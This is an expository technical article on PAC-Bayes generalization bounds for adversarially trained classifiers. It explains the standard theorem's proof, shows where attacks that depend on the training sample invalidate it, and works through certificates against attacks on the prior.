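# PAC-Bayes guarantees when adversarial training data depends on the current model

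## PAC-Bayes bounds and the adversarial training loop

PAC-Bayes theory gives upper bounds, computable from the training data, on a learned predictor's error on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and each bound holds with a stated probability over the random draw of the training data. Adversarial training aims to make classifiers, mostly neural networks, withstand small malicious changes to their inputs by training them on inputs changed in this way. Using PAC-Bayes to bound a network's error under attack is difficult because the standard theorem assumes a loss fixed before the data are drawn, while adversarial training keeps recomputing the altered inputs from a network that those same data have shaped.

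### Risk, prior and posterior

An example is a pair $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is an input such as an image and $y$ is its label. A fixed but unknown distribution $D$ generates the examples, and the sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ consists of $m$ independent draws from it. A hypothesis $h$ is one predictor, for instance a neural network with one setting of its weights $w$. The loss $\ell(h, z)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly $h$ does on $z$. Most certificates use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk and the empirical risk of $h$ are

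$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,\ell(h, z), \qquad R_S(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h, z_i).$$

With the 0-1 loss, the empirical risk is the error rate on the training data and the true risk is the error rate on new data. Nobody can compute the true risk, because $D$ is unknown. If someone picks $h$ before seeing $S$, the two risks are close once $m$ is large, by the law of large numbers. But they can be far apart when someone picks $h$ for doing well on $S$, so a generalization bound has to account for that selection.

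PAC-Bayes bounds use two probability distributions over hypotheses. The prior $P$ is fixed before anyone looks at the sample $S$ that the bound uses. The posterior $Q$ is the distribution that training produces, and it may depend on $S$ in any way. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* that these priors have only indirect links with Bayesian ones. $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule, and a prior that reflects nobody's beliefs still gives a valid bound, though usually a poor one. For a neural network, $P$ is often a Gaussian centred on randomly chosen initial weights, and $Q$ a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

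The size of the charge depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q} \ln \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)},$$

which is zero when $Q = P$ and grows as $Q$ puts weight on hypotheses that $P$ considered unlikely. If both clouds have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and their centres are $w_0$ and $w$, it equals $\|w - w_0\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$: the squared distance that training moved the weights, measured against the width of the cloud. From here on this quantity is "the KL term".

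The theorem bounds the Gibbs risk $R_D(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q} R_D(h)$, which is the average risk over $Q$. Its empirical counterpart is $R_S(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q} R_S(h)$. The Gibbs classifier, whose risk is $R_D(Q)$, draws a new hypothesis from $Q$ for every input, so it can label the same image differently on two occasions.

### The standard theorem

In the form that Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, recall, the theorem is as follows. Take a loss in $[0,1]$, a prior $P$ fixed before the draw of $S$, and a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

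$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\big\|\,R_D(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The small kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) = p\,\big[\ln p - \ln q\big] + (1-p)\,\big[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big].$$

It is zero when $p = q$ and increases as $q$ rises above $p$, so bounding it limits how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk. On the right-hand side, $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows as the required confidence increases, and the factor $2\sqrt{m}$ accounts for the random fluctuation of the empirical risk around the true risk.

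The theorem is useful in practice mainly because it covers every posterior. With probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, the inequality holds for all $Q$ at once. The trainer can therefore use $S$ to search for a $Q$ for as long as they like, then apply the bound to the one they choose without correcting it for the search. The prior $P$ and the loss, however, must be chosen without looking at $S$.

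To get a number out of the inequality one looks for the largest $q$ above the empirical risk at which it still holds. There is no closed formula for this, but a computer finds it immediately. A cruder version can be solved by hand. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) \ge 2(q-p)^2$, turns the theorem into

$$R_D(Q) \;\le\; R_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

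The square-root form comes from David McAllester's bounds of the late 1990s. John Langford and Matthias Seeger found the sharper kl form in 2001, and Andreas Maurer tightened its dependence on $m$ in 2004. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) describes this history and several later refinements.

Take $m = 50{,}000$, the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Let the KL term be 2,500 and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $2\sqrt{m}/\delta$ is about 8,944, its logarithm is 9.1, and the gap is

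$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}500 + 9.1}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.158.$$

With 95% confidence, a Gibbs classifier with a training error of 5% therefore has a true error of at most 20.8%. The kl form lowers this bound to 14.9%. At a training error of 30%, the two forms nearly agree (45.8% and 45.5%), so the simpler form is almost as tight when errors are high, as they often are under attack.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the KL term. Cutting the failure probability a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the gap only from 0.1584 to 0.1585, whereas halving the KL term lowers it to 0.112. Once the KL term reaches about 100,000, the gap alone is 1, and the bound is vacuous because it allows an error rate of 100%.

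The worked example's KL term of 2,500 amounts to 0.05 per training example, which is slightly optimistic but of the right order. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports measurements on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, for networks trained to minimize PAC-Bayes bounds directly. With priors centred on random initial weights, the KL term per example ran from about 0.06 to 0.19. The best certificate for a convolutional network with such a prior was 21.7%, which is informative but more than four times the measured test error of 5.1%. CIFAR-10 is harder. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) report what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on it, using priors that did not depend on the training images.

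### From the Gibbs classifier to a fixed predictor

Few people want a classifier whose predictions are random. One alternative is the majority vote, which weights each hypothesis's vote by $Q$ and returns the label with the largest total weight. Its risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. If the vote is wrong on an example, then hypotheses holding at least half the weight are wrong on it, so the Gibbs classifier errs there with probability at least one half. Averaging over examples gives the factor of 2. In the worked example, a Gibbs bound of 14.9% becomes a bound of just under 30% for the vote.

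The factor of two can be about right or far too pessimistic. Suppose voters with 51% of the weight are wrong on a fifth of all examples, and no voters are wrong on the rest. The Gibbs risk is then 10.2%, so the bound on the vote's risk is 20.4%, close to its actual risk of 20%. Suppose instead that on every example, voters with 49% of the weight are wrong. The Gibbs risk is then 49% and the bound is 98%, but the vote never errs. Germain and colleagues use a case of this second kind to argue that the Gibbs risk alone cannot capture how voters compensate for one another's mistakes.

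People usually deploy a single network with fixed weights. Disintegrated bounds, which Bastian and colleagues build on, cover one hypothesis drawn once from $Q$. In one version, the complexity term is $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$ at that hypothesis instead of its average over $Q$. Disintegrated bounds change which predictor the guarantee covers, but they still require the prior and the loss to be fixed before the sample is drawn.

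### The adversarial training loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. To study such inputs one fixes a set $B$ of allowed perturbations, typically all $\varepsilon$ whose norm is at most some radius $b$. The worst-case adversarial risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss when each input suffers the most damaging allowed perturbation:

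$$R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, \max_{\varepsilon \in B} \ell\big(h, (x+\varepsilon, y)\big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed training networks by minimizing this kind of quantity over the weights, with an inner maximization over perturbations. Nearly a decade later, most adversarial training is still based on this method.

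For a neural network nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). In ordinary training the inputs stay put and the weights move downhill on the loss. PGD holds the weights $w$ still and moves the *input* uphill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+B}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$L$ is a smooth training loss such as cross-entropy, since the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+B}$ moves any result outside the permitted region to the nearest point in it. The formula uses the sign of the gradient because this version limits the change to each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by at most 8, and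 they took 7 steps of size 2.

The whole loop then goes:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the sample $S$.
2. For each example in the batch, start from a random point in the allowed region around $x$ and run PGD against the current weights $w_t$, which gives a perturbed input $x + \varepsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed batch, treating the perturbations as constants, and take one descent step to new weights $w_{t+1}$.
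4. Throw the perturbations away and return to step 1. When the same image comes round again, PGD starts afresh against the weights of that moment.

Step 3 treats the perturbations as constants even though they depend on $w_t$. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when the perturbations are exact maximizers, because the gradient computed this way gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, whose losses have kinks and whose attacks find only approximate maximizers. They relied on the observation that the adversarial training loss still decreased steadily.

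In a linear model, the worst perturbation of a given Euclidean length is parallel to the weight vector, so it changes when the direction of the weights changes. Suppose the weights are $(3, 4)$, the radius is 0.5, and a high score is correct for the example. The most damaging perturbation is then $(-0.3, -0.4)$, which lowers the score by 2.5. If one training step changes the weights to $(4, 3)$, the most damaging perturbation becomes $(-0.4, -0.3)$, which also lowers the score by 2.5, while the old one now lowers it by only 2.4.

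Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses models of roughly this kind and notes that each update depends on the current weights, the new example and the perturbation of that example. Sabelli studies a streaming setting, where each step uses a new example. Ordinary adversarial training makes many passes over the same $m$ examples, so after the first pass PGD attacks each image using weights that the image helped to set. The resulting perturbations then affect the next weights.

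The same circular dependence arises in training a posterior. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot et al., 2021) includes a loop that attacks each batch through the majority vote of the current posterior $Q_t$, then adjusts $Q_t$ to lower a PAC-Bayes bound evaluated on the perturbed batch.

### Does the bound still apply?

Suppose training ends with a posterior $Q$ centred on the final weights, a KL term of 2,500, and a 30% error rate for $Q$ on 50,000 perturbed training images. The trainer can put these figures into the theorem and get 45.5%, but is that still an upper bound on the error on new examples?

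The theorem as stated does not settle the matter, because it concerns $m$ independent draws from $D$ and a loss chosen in advance. The perturbed images do not come from $D$, and they are not obviously independent of one another, since each perturbation was computed from weights that depend on all 50,000 images. The meaning of "new examples" is also unclear. A new image has no perturbation until someone attacks it, so the guarantee has to specify the attack.

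A perturbation kernel is a rule that assigns to each example a probability distribution over perturbations. PGD with a random start, run against one fixed set of weights, is an example. The expected loss under a stated kernel is the attack-specific risk, which never exceeds the worst-case adversarial risk for the same allowed set. In the 2017 experiments, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of clean test images. A single gradient step raised the error to 43.9%, 7 steps of PGD to 50.0%, and 20 steps to 54.2%, all within the same pixel limit. A valid bound on the error under the single-step attack would not apply to the 20-step error.

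Empirical results also give reason to doubt the 45.5%. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports that the difference between training and test error under attack can reach 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while the difference on clean images is small. A gap of 0.5 is more than three times the 0.158 of the worked example. The theorem could still hold for a network with such a gap, because the network may have moved very far from its prior, and the square-root form permits a gap of 0.5 once the KL term reaches about 25,000. But the theorem may instead have stopped applying when the attack began to depend on the weights. The measured gap alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

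Much turns on what information goes into the perturbation. An attack on an example may depend on any of the following, alone or together:

- The example itself, its input and its label. Random noise whose strength varies with the brightness of the image needs nothing else.
- The hypothesis being scored. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, build this into their notation by writing the weights as a subscript on the perturbation, and PGD run separately against each network drawn from $Q$ has this form.
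- The prior. An attacker can compute perturbations from a network drawn from $P$, or from the vote of all hypotheses under $P$, before training on $S$ begins.
- The posterior. The attacker in the experiments of Viallard and colleagues knows the set of voters, the prior and the posterior, and so could aim at the final majority vote instead of at any single voter.
- The rest of the sample. An attacker might train a substitute network on the same images and attack that, or fit one perturbation that fools the classifier on as many training images as possible.

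An attack is adaptive if it is computed from a model, or by an attacker, that learned from the training sample. The PGD attack in step 2 is adaptive from the first weight update onwards. Its formula uses only the example and the current weights, but those weights depend on every earlier batch.

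## Where the proof needs the attack to be fixed before the data

The proof of the standard theorem uses the independence of the training examples in only one line. An attack chosen using those examples can invalidate that line, but the other lines hold for any attack. Going through the proof shows which attacks leave the theorem valid, including some that seem likely to break it.

### The proof

Take one hypothesis $h$, chosen before the sample, with true risk $p = R_D(h)$, and let the loss be the 0-1 loss. On $m$ independent examples, $h$ makes exactly $k$ errors with the binomial probability $\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$. The proof measures how far the observed error rate $k/m$ lies from $p$ by $m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m\|p)$, and averages the exponential of this quantity over all samples. Written out, the average is

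$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h)\|R_D(h))} = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}\cdot\frac{(k/m)^k(1-k/m)^{m-k}}{p^k(1-p)^{m-k}}.$$

The powers of $p$ cancel, so the sum depends only on $m$. For $m = 10{,}000$ it is about 126. Maurer's upper bound, which also covers losses strictly between 0 and 1, is $2\sqrt{m}$, or 200 here. Such an average is called an exponential moment. It gives large deviations far more weight than small ones, so it can be small only if large deviations are rare.

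The cancellation relies on two facts. The losses on the $m$ examples are independent, which makes the error count binomial, and their mean is the same $p$ that appears in the kl, which is the risk being bounded.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial sum and gets a slightly different bound with the same argument. Either way, this step covers only an $h$ fixed before the data is drawn, and the rest of the proof extends it to hypotheses chosen from the data.

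The next step brings in the prior. Since the exponential moment is at most $2\sqrt{m}$ for every single $h$, it is also at most $2\sqrt{m}$ on average over $h \sim P$. Exchanging the two averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h)\|R_D(h))} = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, \mathbb{E}_S\, e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h)\|R_D(h))} \le 2\sqrt{m}.$$

The inner expectation on the left is over hypotheses for a fixed sample, which is the situation of a trainer with a single dataset, while the one on the right is over samples for a fixed hypothesis. Exchanging the two expectations (Fubini's theorem) works because $P$ is the same for every $S$. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, identify this step as a place where their proof needs a data-free prior. If $P$ depended on $S$, we could not hold $h$ fixed while the sample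 varied. The exchange requires almost nothing of the loss, since the exponential is positive.

The inner average on the left, $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h)\|R_D(h))}$, is now a positive random number that depends only on the sample. The proof's entire failure probability comes from applying Markov's inequality to this average. By that inequality, a positive random number exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average is at most $2\sqrt{m}/\delta$, which is 4,000 for $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

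The last step is a change of measure from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $\varphi$ of the hypothesis and any distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\varphi(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{\varphi(h)}.$$

To prove the inequality, we can rewrite the average over $P$ as an average over $Q$ with weights $P(h)/Q(h)$, which shows that $\mathbb{E}_{P}\,e^{\varphi}$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q\, e^{\varphi(h) - \ln (Q(h)/P(h))}$. The average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so taking logarithms gives the inequality. It involves no sampling probability and holds for each $S$ separately, which is why the theorem covers every posterior. Setting $\varphi(h) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h)\|R_D(h))$ and using the convexity of kl to move the average over $Q$ inside yields the standard theorem.

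Published proofs take these steps in different orders. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) applies Markov's inequality to the average over the prior, as here, while Alquier changes measure first. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) exchanges the averages before applying Hoeffding's inequality to derive McAllester's square-root bound. But in every version, the inequality about random samples applies to one fixed $h$ at a time.

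Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, separate the parts cleanly. They take an arbitrary function $f(S,h)$ of the sample and the hypothesis and show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\, f(S,h) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{\xi}{\delta}, \qquad \xi = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{f(S,h)}.$$

This inequality holds without independent data, a bounded loss or a data-free prior. Those assumptions are needed only to bound $\xi$. So if the attack depends on the sample, the inequality still holds, but the proof that $\xi$ is at most $2\sqrt{m}$ no longer applies.

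### Putting an attack into the loss

Let $\omega$ be a perturbation kernel, so that $\omega(\cdot\,|\,z)$ is the distribution of the perturbation $\varepsilon$ applied to the example $z = (x,y)$. The attacked loss is

$$\ell_\omega(h, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\omega(\cdot|z)}\; \ell\big(h, (x+\varepsilon, y)\big).$$

The loss $\ell_\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, like $\ell$. If we fix the attack $\omega$ before drawing $S$, then $\ell_\omega$ is just another loss function, and every step of the proof holds with $\ell_\omega$ in place of $\ell$. The result bounds the attack-specific risk under $\omega$.

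For any other attack, the proof no longer bounds the exponential moment if the loss of a fixed $h$ on training example $z_i$ also depends on the other training examples.

| Source of the perturbation | What the loss of a fixed $h$ on $z_i$ depends on | Standard theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The example alone, or noise | $z_i$ | applies |
| The prior, or a network trained on other data | $z_i$ | applies |
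| The hypothesis being scored | $z_i$ | applies |
| The posterior as a whole: its vote, or the network at its centre | $z_i$ and the rest of $S$ | does not apply |
| An earlier checkpoint from training on $S$ | $z_i$ and the rest of $S$ | does not apply |
| A substitute network, or one universal perturbation, fitted to $S$ | $z_i$ and the rest of $S$ | does not apply |

Viallard and colleagues use a kernel that depends on the example but not on the voter, and they state that it "must be defined a priori". The attacker may still use a large network trained on millions of other images, because "the data" in the theorem means only the sample $S$ used to compute the certificate. The attacker may also target the prior, as Viallard and colleagues do.

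Some dependence between perturbations is harmless too. If an attacker adds one random noise pattern to every image, all the losses depend on that pattern. But the pattern can be drawn independently of the sample, so the losses are independent once the pattern is fixed, and the theorem bounds the error under that pattern. An attacker might also make 100 perturbed copies of each image, which don't count as 100 separate examples because they depend on the same image. Viallard and colleagues handle these copies with a PAC-Bayes bound for dependent data, in which the denominator is still the number of original images, however many copies there are. A simpler argument gives the same denominator. Averaging the loss over the copies of each image leaves one number per image, and these numbers are independent of each other.

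Attacks on the hypothesis being scored cause the most confusion. PGD run against $h$ gives a perturbation $\varepsilon(h,z)$, and the attacked loss is $\ell\big(h, (x+\varepsilon(h,z), y)\big)$. This loss is a fixed function of the pair $(h,z)$, although it looks circular because the final network learned from $S$ and the perturbations come from that network. In the linear model of the previous section, for example, the worst perturbation of length 0.5 is $-0.5\,w/\|w\|$ for an example that should score high. Training determines the weights, but the formula that turns weights into perturbations was fixed before anyone drew the data. For a fixed $w$, the attacked losses on the $m$ examples are therefore independent if the examples are.

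Viallard and colleagues use this fact in their own proof. For each voter, they pick the most damaging of the sampled perturbations, which may differ between voters, and observe that the resulting losses are still independent and identically distributed for any given voter. The exact worst-case loss, which is the maximum over $B$, also depends only on $h$ and $z$. This is consistent with the robust bound that Jin and colleagues recall from Farnia and colleagues, in which the prior must be independent of the training data and the attack enters through a complexity term that varies with the attack method.

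The proof requires the rule for computing the loss from a hypothesis and an example to be fixed before the sample $S$ is drawn. The rule can depend on $S$ only through the hypothesis and example it is given. This requirement is often shortened to say that perturbations must be independent of the learned model, but that version is too strict. It would forbid the most natural robustness test, which is to attack the network one intends to deploy.

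The attack's details must also be fixed before the data, including the number of PGD steps and the step size, because changing either gives a different rule. An implementation can also accidentally make an image's perturbation depend on the other images in its batch. Many networks contain batch normalization, which in training mode rescales the network's internal signals using averages over the current batch, so running PGD in that mode creates this dependence.

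Now suppose the attacker targets the posterior as a whole. A common shortcut for Gaussian posteriors would be to run PGD once, against the network at the centre of $Q$, and score many networks drawn from $Q$ on the same perturbed images. For a fixed $h$, the loss on $z_i$ is $\ell\big(h, (x_i + \varepsilon(\bar w(S), z_i), y_i)\big)$, where $\bar w(S)$ is the centre. Replacing one training image changes $\bar w(S)$, and with it the perturbations of all the other images and the losses of $h$ on them. The error count need not be binomial, and the mean training loss need not equal the mean loss on new examples. Running PGD separately against each drawn network avoids the problem, although the two procedures may look almost the same in code.

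This restriction applies only to the perturbations that enter the empirical risk in the final certificate. Training can still use data-dependent perturbations, because they affect only which $Q$ comes out, and the theorem holds for every $Q$. Viallard and colleagues attack the current model during training, but compute the perturbations for their certificate from the prior.

The 45.5% bound from the previous section depends on how the 30% training error was measured. If the trainer drew networks from the final $Q$ and ran PGD afresh against each one, using settings chosen in advance, then 45.5% plus a small allowance for estimating an average over $Q$ from a limited number of draws is a valid bound on the error of $Q$ under that PGD attack. If the trainer attacked only the centre of $Q$, or took the 30% from the training log, the theorem does not support the 45.5% bound.

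### An attacker that has memorised the sample

How wrong can the formula be when the attack depends on $S$? As wrong as possible, even if no learning takes place.

Let each input be a pair of numbers $(u, v)$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $v = 0.01\,y$, and $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, independent of the label. The hypothesis $h$ predicts the sign of $v$, so it is right on every clean input. We choose $h$ before seeing any data and let both $P$ and $Q$ put all their weight on it, so the KL term is 0. The attacker may move an input by at most 0.02, which is enough to change the sign of $v$ and flip the prediction on any input.

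This attacker keeps a list of the 10,000 training examples. Given an input on the list, it does nothing. Given any other input, it shifts $v$ by $-0.02\,y$. The error rate on the attacked training set is then 0. A new example almost surely has a value of $u$ that is not on the list, so the true error rate under the same attack is 1. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root form gives

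$$0 + \sqrt{\frac{0 + \ln(200/0.05)}{20{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{8.29}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.020.$$

The kl form is even further off, at 0.0008. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that $2\sqrt{m}$ can be sharpened to $2+\sqrt{2m}$, but this changes the square-root figure only in the fourth decimal place. The theorem's $\delta$ allows it to fail on 5% of samples, but here the formula fails on practically all of them.

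The exchange of averages, Markov's inequality and the change of measure still hold, but the bound on the exponential moment fails because the attacked training losses have mean 0, while the risk in question is 1. The losses are still independent, because they all equal 0 and constants are always independent.

Rivasplata and colleagues derive a McAllester-type bound from their general inequality by setting $f = 2m(R_D - R_S)^2$, where the risks here are the attacked ones. In this example $f = 2m = 20{,}000$ for practically every sample, so $\xi = e^{20{,}000}$ instead of something near 200. The inequality then bounds the gap by $\sqrt{20{,}003/20{,}000}$, or about 1.00007, which is true but useless because the gap can never exceed 1. The formula with $2\sqrt{m}$ gave a much smaller bound only because it left out this increase in $\xi$.

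Letting the attack depend on the data can loosen the bound only slightly if the attacker studies $S$ but must choose from a list of $K$ attacks drawn up in advance, such as PGD with 100 combinations of step size and step count. The theorem holds for each attack on the list with failure probability $\delta/K$, so it holds for all $K$ at once with total failure probability at most $\delta$. This adds $\ln K$ alongside the KL term, or 4.6 for $K = 100$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and a KL term of 0, the gap rises from 0.020 to 0.025. The extra term comes from letting the data pick the attack, much as Alquier attributes the corresponding term for $M$ predictors to learning which of them is best.

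For the memorising attacker, the list would be too long to give a useful bound. If inputs came from a finite pool of $N$ possible examples, the attacker's memory could hold any subset of size $m$, and the logarithm of the number of subsets is at least $m\ln(N/m)$. Putting that into the square root gives a gap of at least $\sqrt{\ln(N/m)/2}$, which exceeds 1 once the pool is about 7.4 times as large as the training set. Between these extremes, one can put a prior on attackers as well as on networks and include both in the bound's complexity term. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses a joint bound of this type for models paired with data transformations.

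### Stored adversarial examples

Most attacks fitted to a training set would target the training images rather than spare them. A universal perturbation chosen to cause as many errors as possible on $S$ will tend to do more damage on $S$ than on new images, so the training error will tend to overestimate the error on new images. This is reassuring, although the theorem does not prove it. Old perturbations are more worrying, because they can be weak on the training images without anyone intending it.

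Attacks take up most of the computing time in adversarial training. With the 7 PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used, each image needs 7 gradient computations for the attack and 1 for the weight update. A trainer can save a great deal by attacking once and reusing the results:

1. Train on $S$ to a checkpoint $w_1$.
2. Run PGD against $w_1$ on every training image and store the perturbed images.
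3. Continue training on the stored images, which leads to a posterior $Q$ centred on new weights $w_2$.
4. Measure the error of $Q$ on the stored images and put it into the PAC-Bayes formula.

The error in step 4 may be very low because the later weights could fit those particular images. The bound breaks because $w_1$ learned from $S$ and may respond differently to images it has trained on than to images it has never seen. If $w_1$ were instead the random initial weights, or a network trained on other data, the stored images would come from a kernel fixed in advance, and the KL term would account for however closely the later weights fit them.

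In the two-number example, this can make the guarantee fail completely without a malicious attacker. Suppose the checkpoint is a flexible network whose loss has become perfectly flat in a small region around each training input, but everywhere else rises as $v$ moves towards the wrong sign. PGD started at a training input finds a zero gradient and doesn't move, while PGD started at a new input pushes $v$ across zero. Ordinary PGD against this trained network thus behaves exactly like the attacker with the list. The hypothesis that predicts the sign of $v$ makes no errors on the stored set but fails on every new example attacked in the same way, and the formula again gives 0.020.

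Real networks are unlikely to be so extreme. PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, which would move it out of a small enough flat region, and using the sign of the gradient makes its steps full-sized even where the slope is slight. But a network that fits its training images very confidently can have a loss there so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The sign is then zero too, and PGD does not move. The bias could be large, negligible or even in the safe direction, and the standard theorem does not limit it.

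Even a valid bound for stored examples would cover only new images perturbed against the old checkpoint $w_1$. This is a weaker threat than most people have in mind, because an attacker with access to the finished network would run PGD against that network instead.

Computing the certificate with fresh attacks instead of the stored perturbations solves both problems but takes more computation. With 50,000 images and 20 PGD steps, attacking one network takes a million gradient computations, and attacking 100 networks drawn from $Q$ takes 100 million. The trainer can still use stored examples for training, where they are harmless, and run the fresh attacks only once, at the end.

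In one situation, the certificate itself can use perturbations stored while the model was still learning. Chugg and colleagues allow the loss function to change from one example to the next, as long as it depends only on earlier examples. If images arrive in a stream and each is attacked using weights learned only from the images before it, the stored perturbations meet this condition, and later weights can be trained on them without restriction. The bound then applies to the average risk over the whole sequence of attacks. The condition fails on a second pass through the same images, because the weights used to attack each image have already been trained on it.

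## Certifying against attacks on the prior

Aiming an attack at a model that existed before anyone used the certifying sample keeps the attack from depending on that sample. In PAC-Bayes, the prior is always such a model. Viallard and colleagues used this idea to develop two measures of robustness, a bound for each, and a training algorithm. Their certificates are valid and often informative, but they cover attacks on the prior, while most people would rather know about attacks on the finished classifier.

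### Two averaged risks

The method handles two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. Each voter $h$ gives an input a score between $-1$ and $+1$, and the majority vote $H_Q$ predicts the sign of the average score under $Q$. Finding the perturbation that most damages this vote is intractable, so the method draws perturbations from a kernel $\omega$ instead. The averaged adversarial risk is

$$R_\omega(H_Q) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\varepsilon\sim\omega(\cdot|x,y)}\big[H_Q(x+\varepsilon)\neq y\big],$$

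which is the attack-specific risk of the majority vote.

This measure can be too optimistic, because it allows the attacker only one draw per example. If a tenth of the kernel's perturbations fool the vote on some image, that image contributes just 0.1 to the risk, although an attacker who kept trying would soon succeed. The averaged-max adversarial risk therefore allows $n$ independent draws and counts an error if any of them works:

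$$A_{\omega,n}(H_Q) = \Pr\big[H_Q(x+\varepsilon_j)\neq y \text{ for some } j\le n\big].$$

The same image now contributes 0.65 with $n=10$ and more than 0.9999 with $n=100$.

If all the draws come from the allowed set $B$, the risks have a fixed order:

$$R_\omega(H_Q)\;\le\; A_{\omega,n}(H_Q)\;\le\; R_D^{\mathrm{adv}}(H_Q).$$

The middle term can grow with $n$, but only towards the risk under the worst perturbations the kernel can produce, which may be lower than the worst-case risk on the right. If the kernel always returns the same perturbation for an image, the risk is the same for every $n$.

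### The two theorems

Both theorems use the linear loss $\tfrac12\big(1-y\,h(x+\varepsilon)\big)$, which ranges from 0 for a confident correct prediction to 1 for a confident wrong one. Its average over $Q$ serves as the Gibbs risk. The vote's error is at most twice this average, so every certificate for the vote is double the bound on the linear loss.

Let $\bar R_S(Q)$ be the average linear loss over $m$ images with $n$ perturbations each, and $\bar R_D(Q)$ its expected value on new images attacked in the same way. Theorem 6 of the paper gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every posterior $Q$,

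$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\bar R_S(Q)\,\big\|\,\bar R_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The averaged-max risk needs more care. Which of the $n$ perturbations does the vote most harm depends on $Q$, so the standard theorem does not apply directly. Theorem 7 gets around this by letting every voter face its own worst perturbation, which the standard theorem does allow. One perturbation chosen against the vote as a whole cannot cause more average loss than separate perturbations chosen against each voter. With $\bar A_D(Q)$ for the linear-loss version of the averaged-max risk, the result is

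$$\bar A_D(Q)\le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\max_{j\le n}\tfrac12\big(1-y_i h(x_i+\varepsilon_{ij})\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

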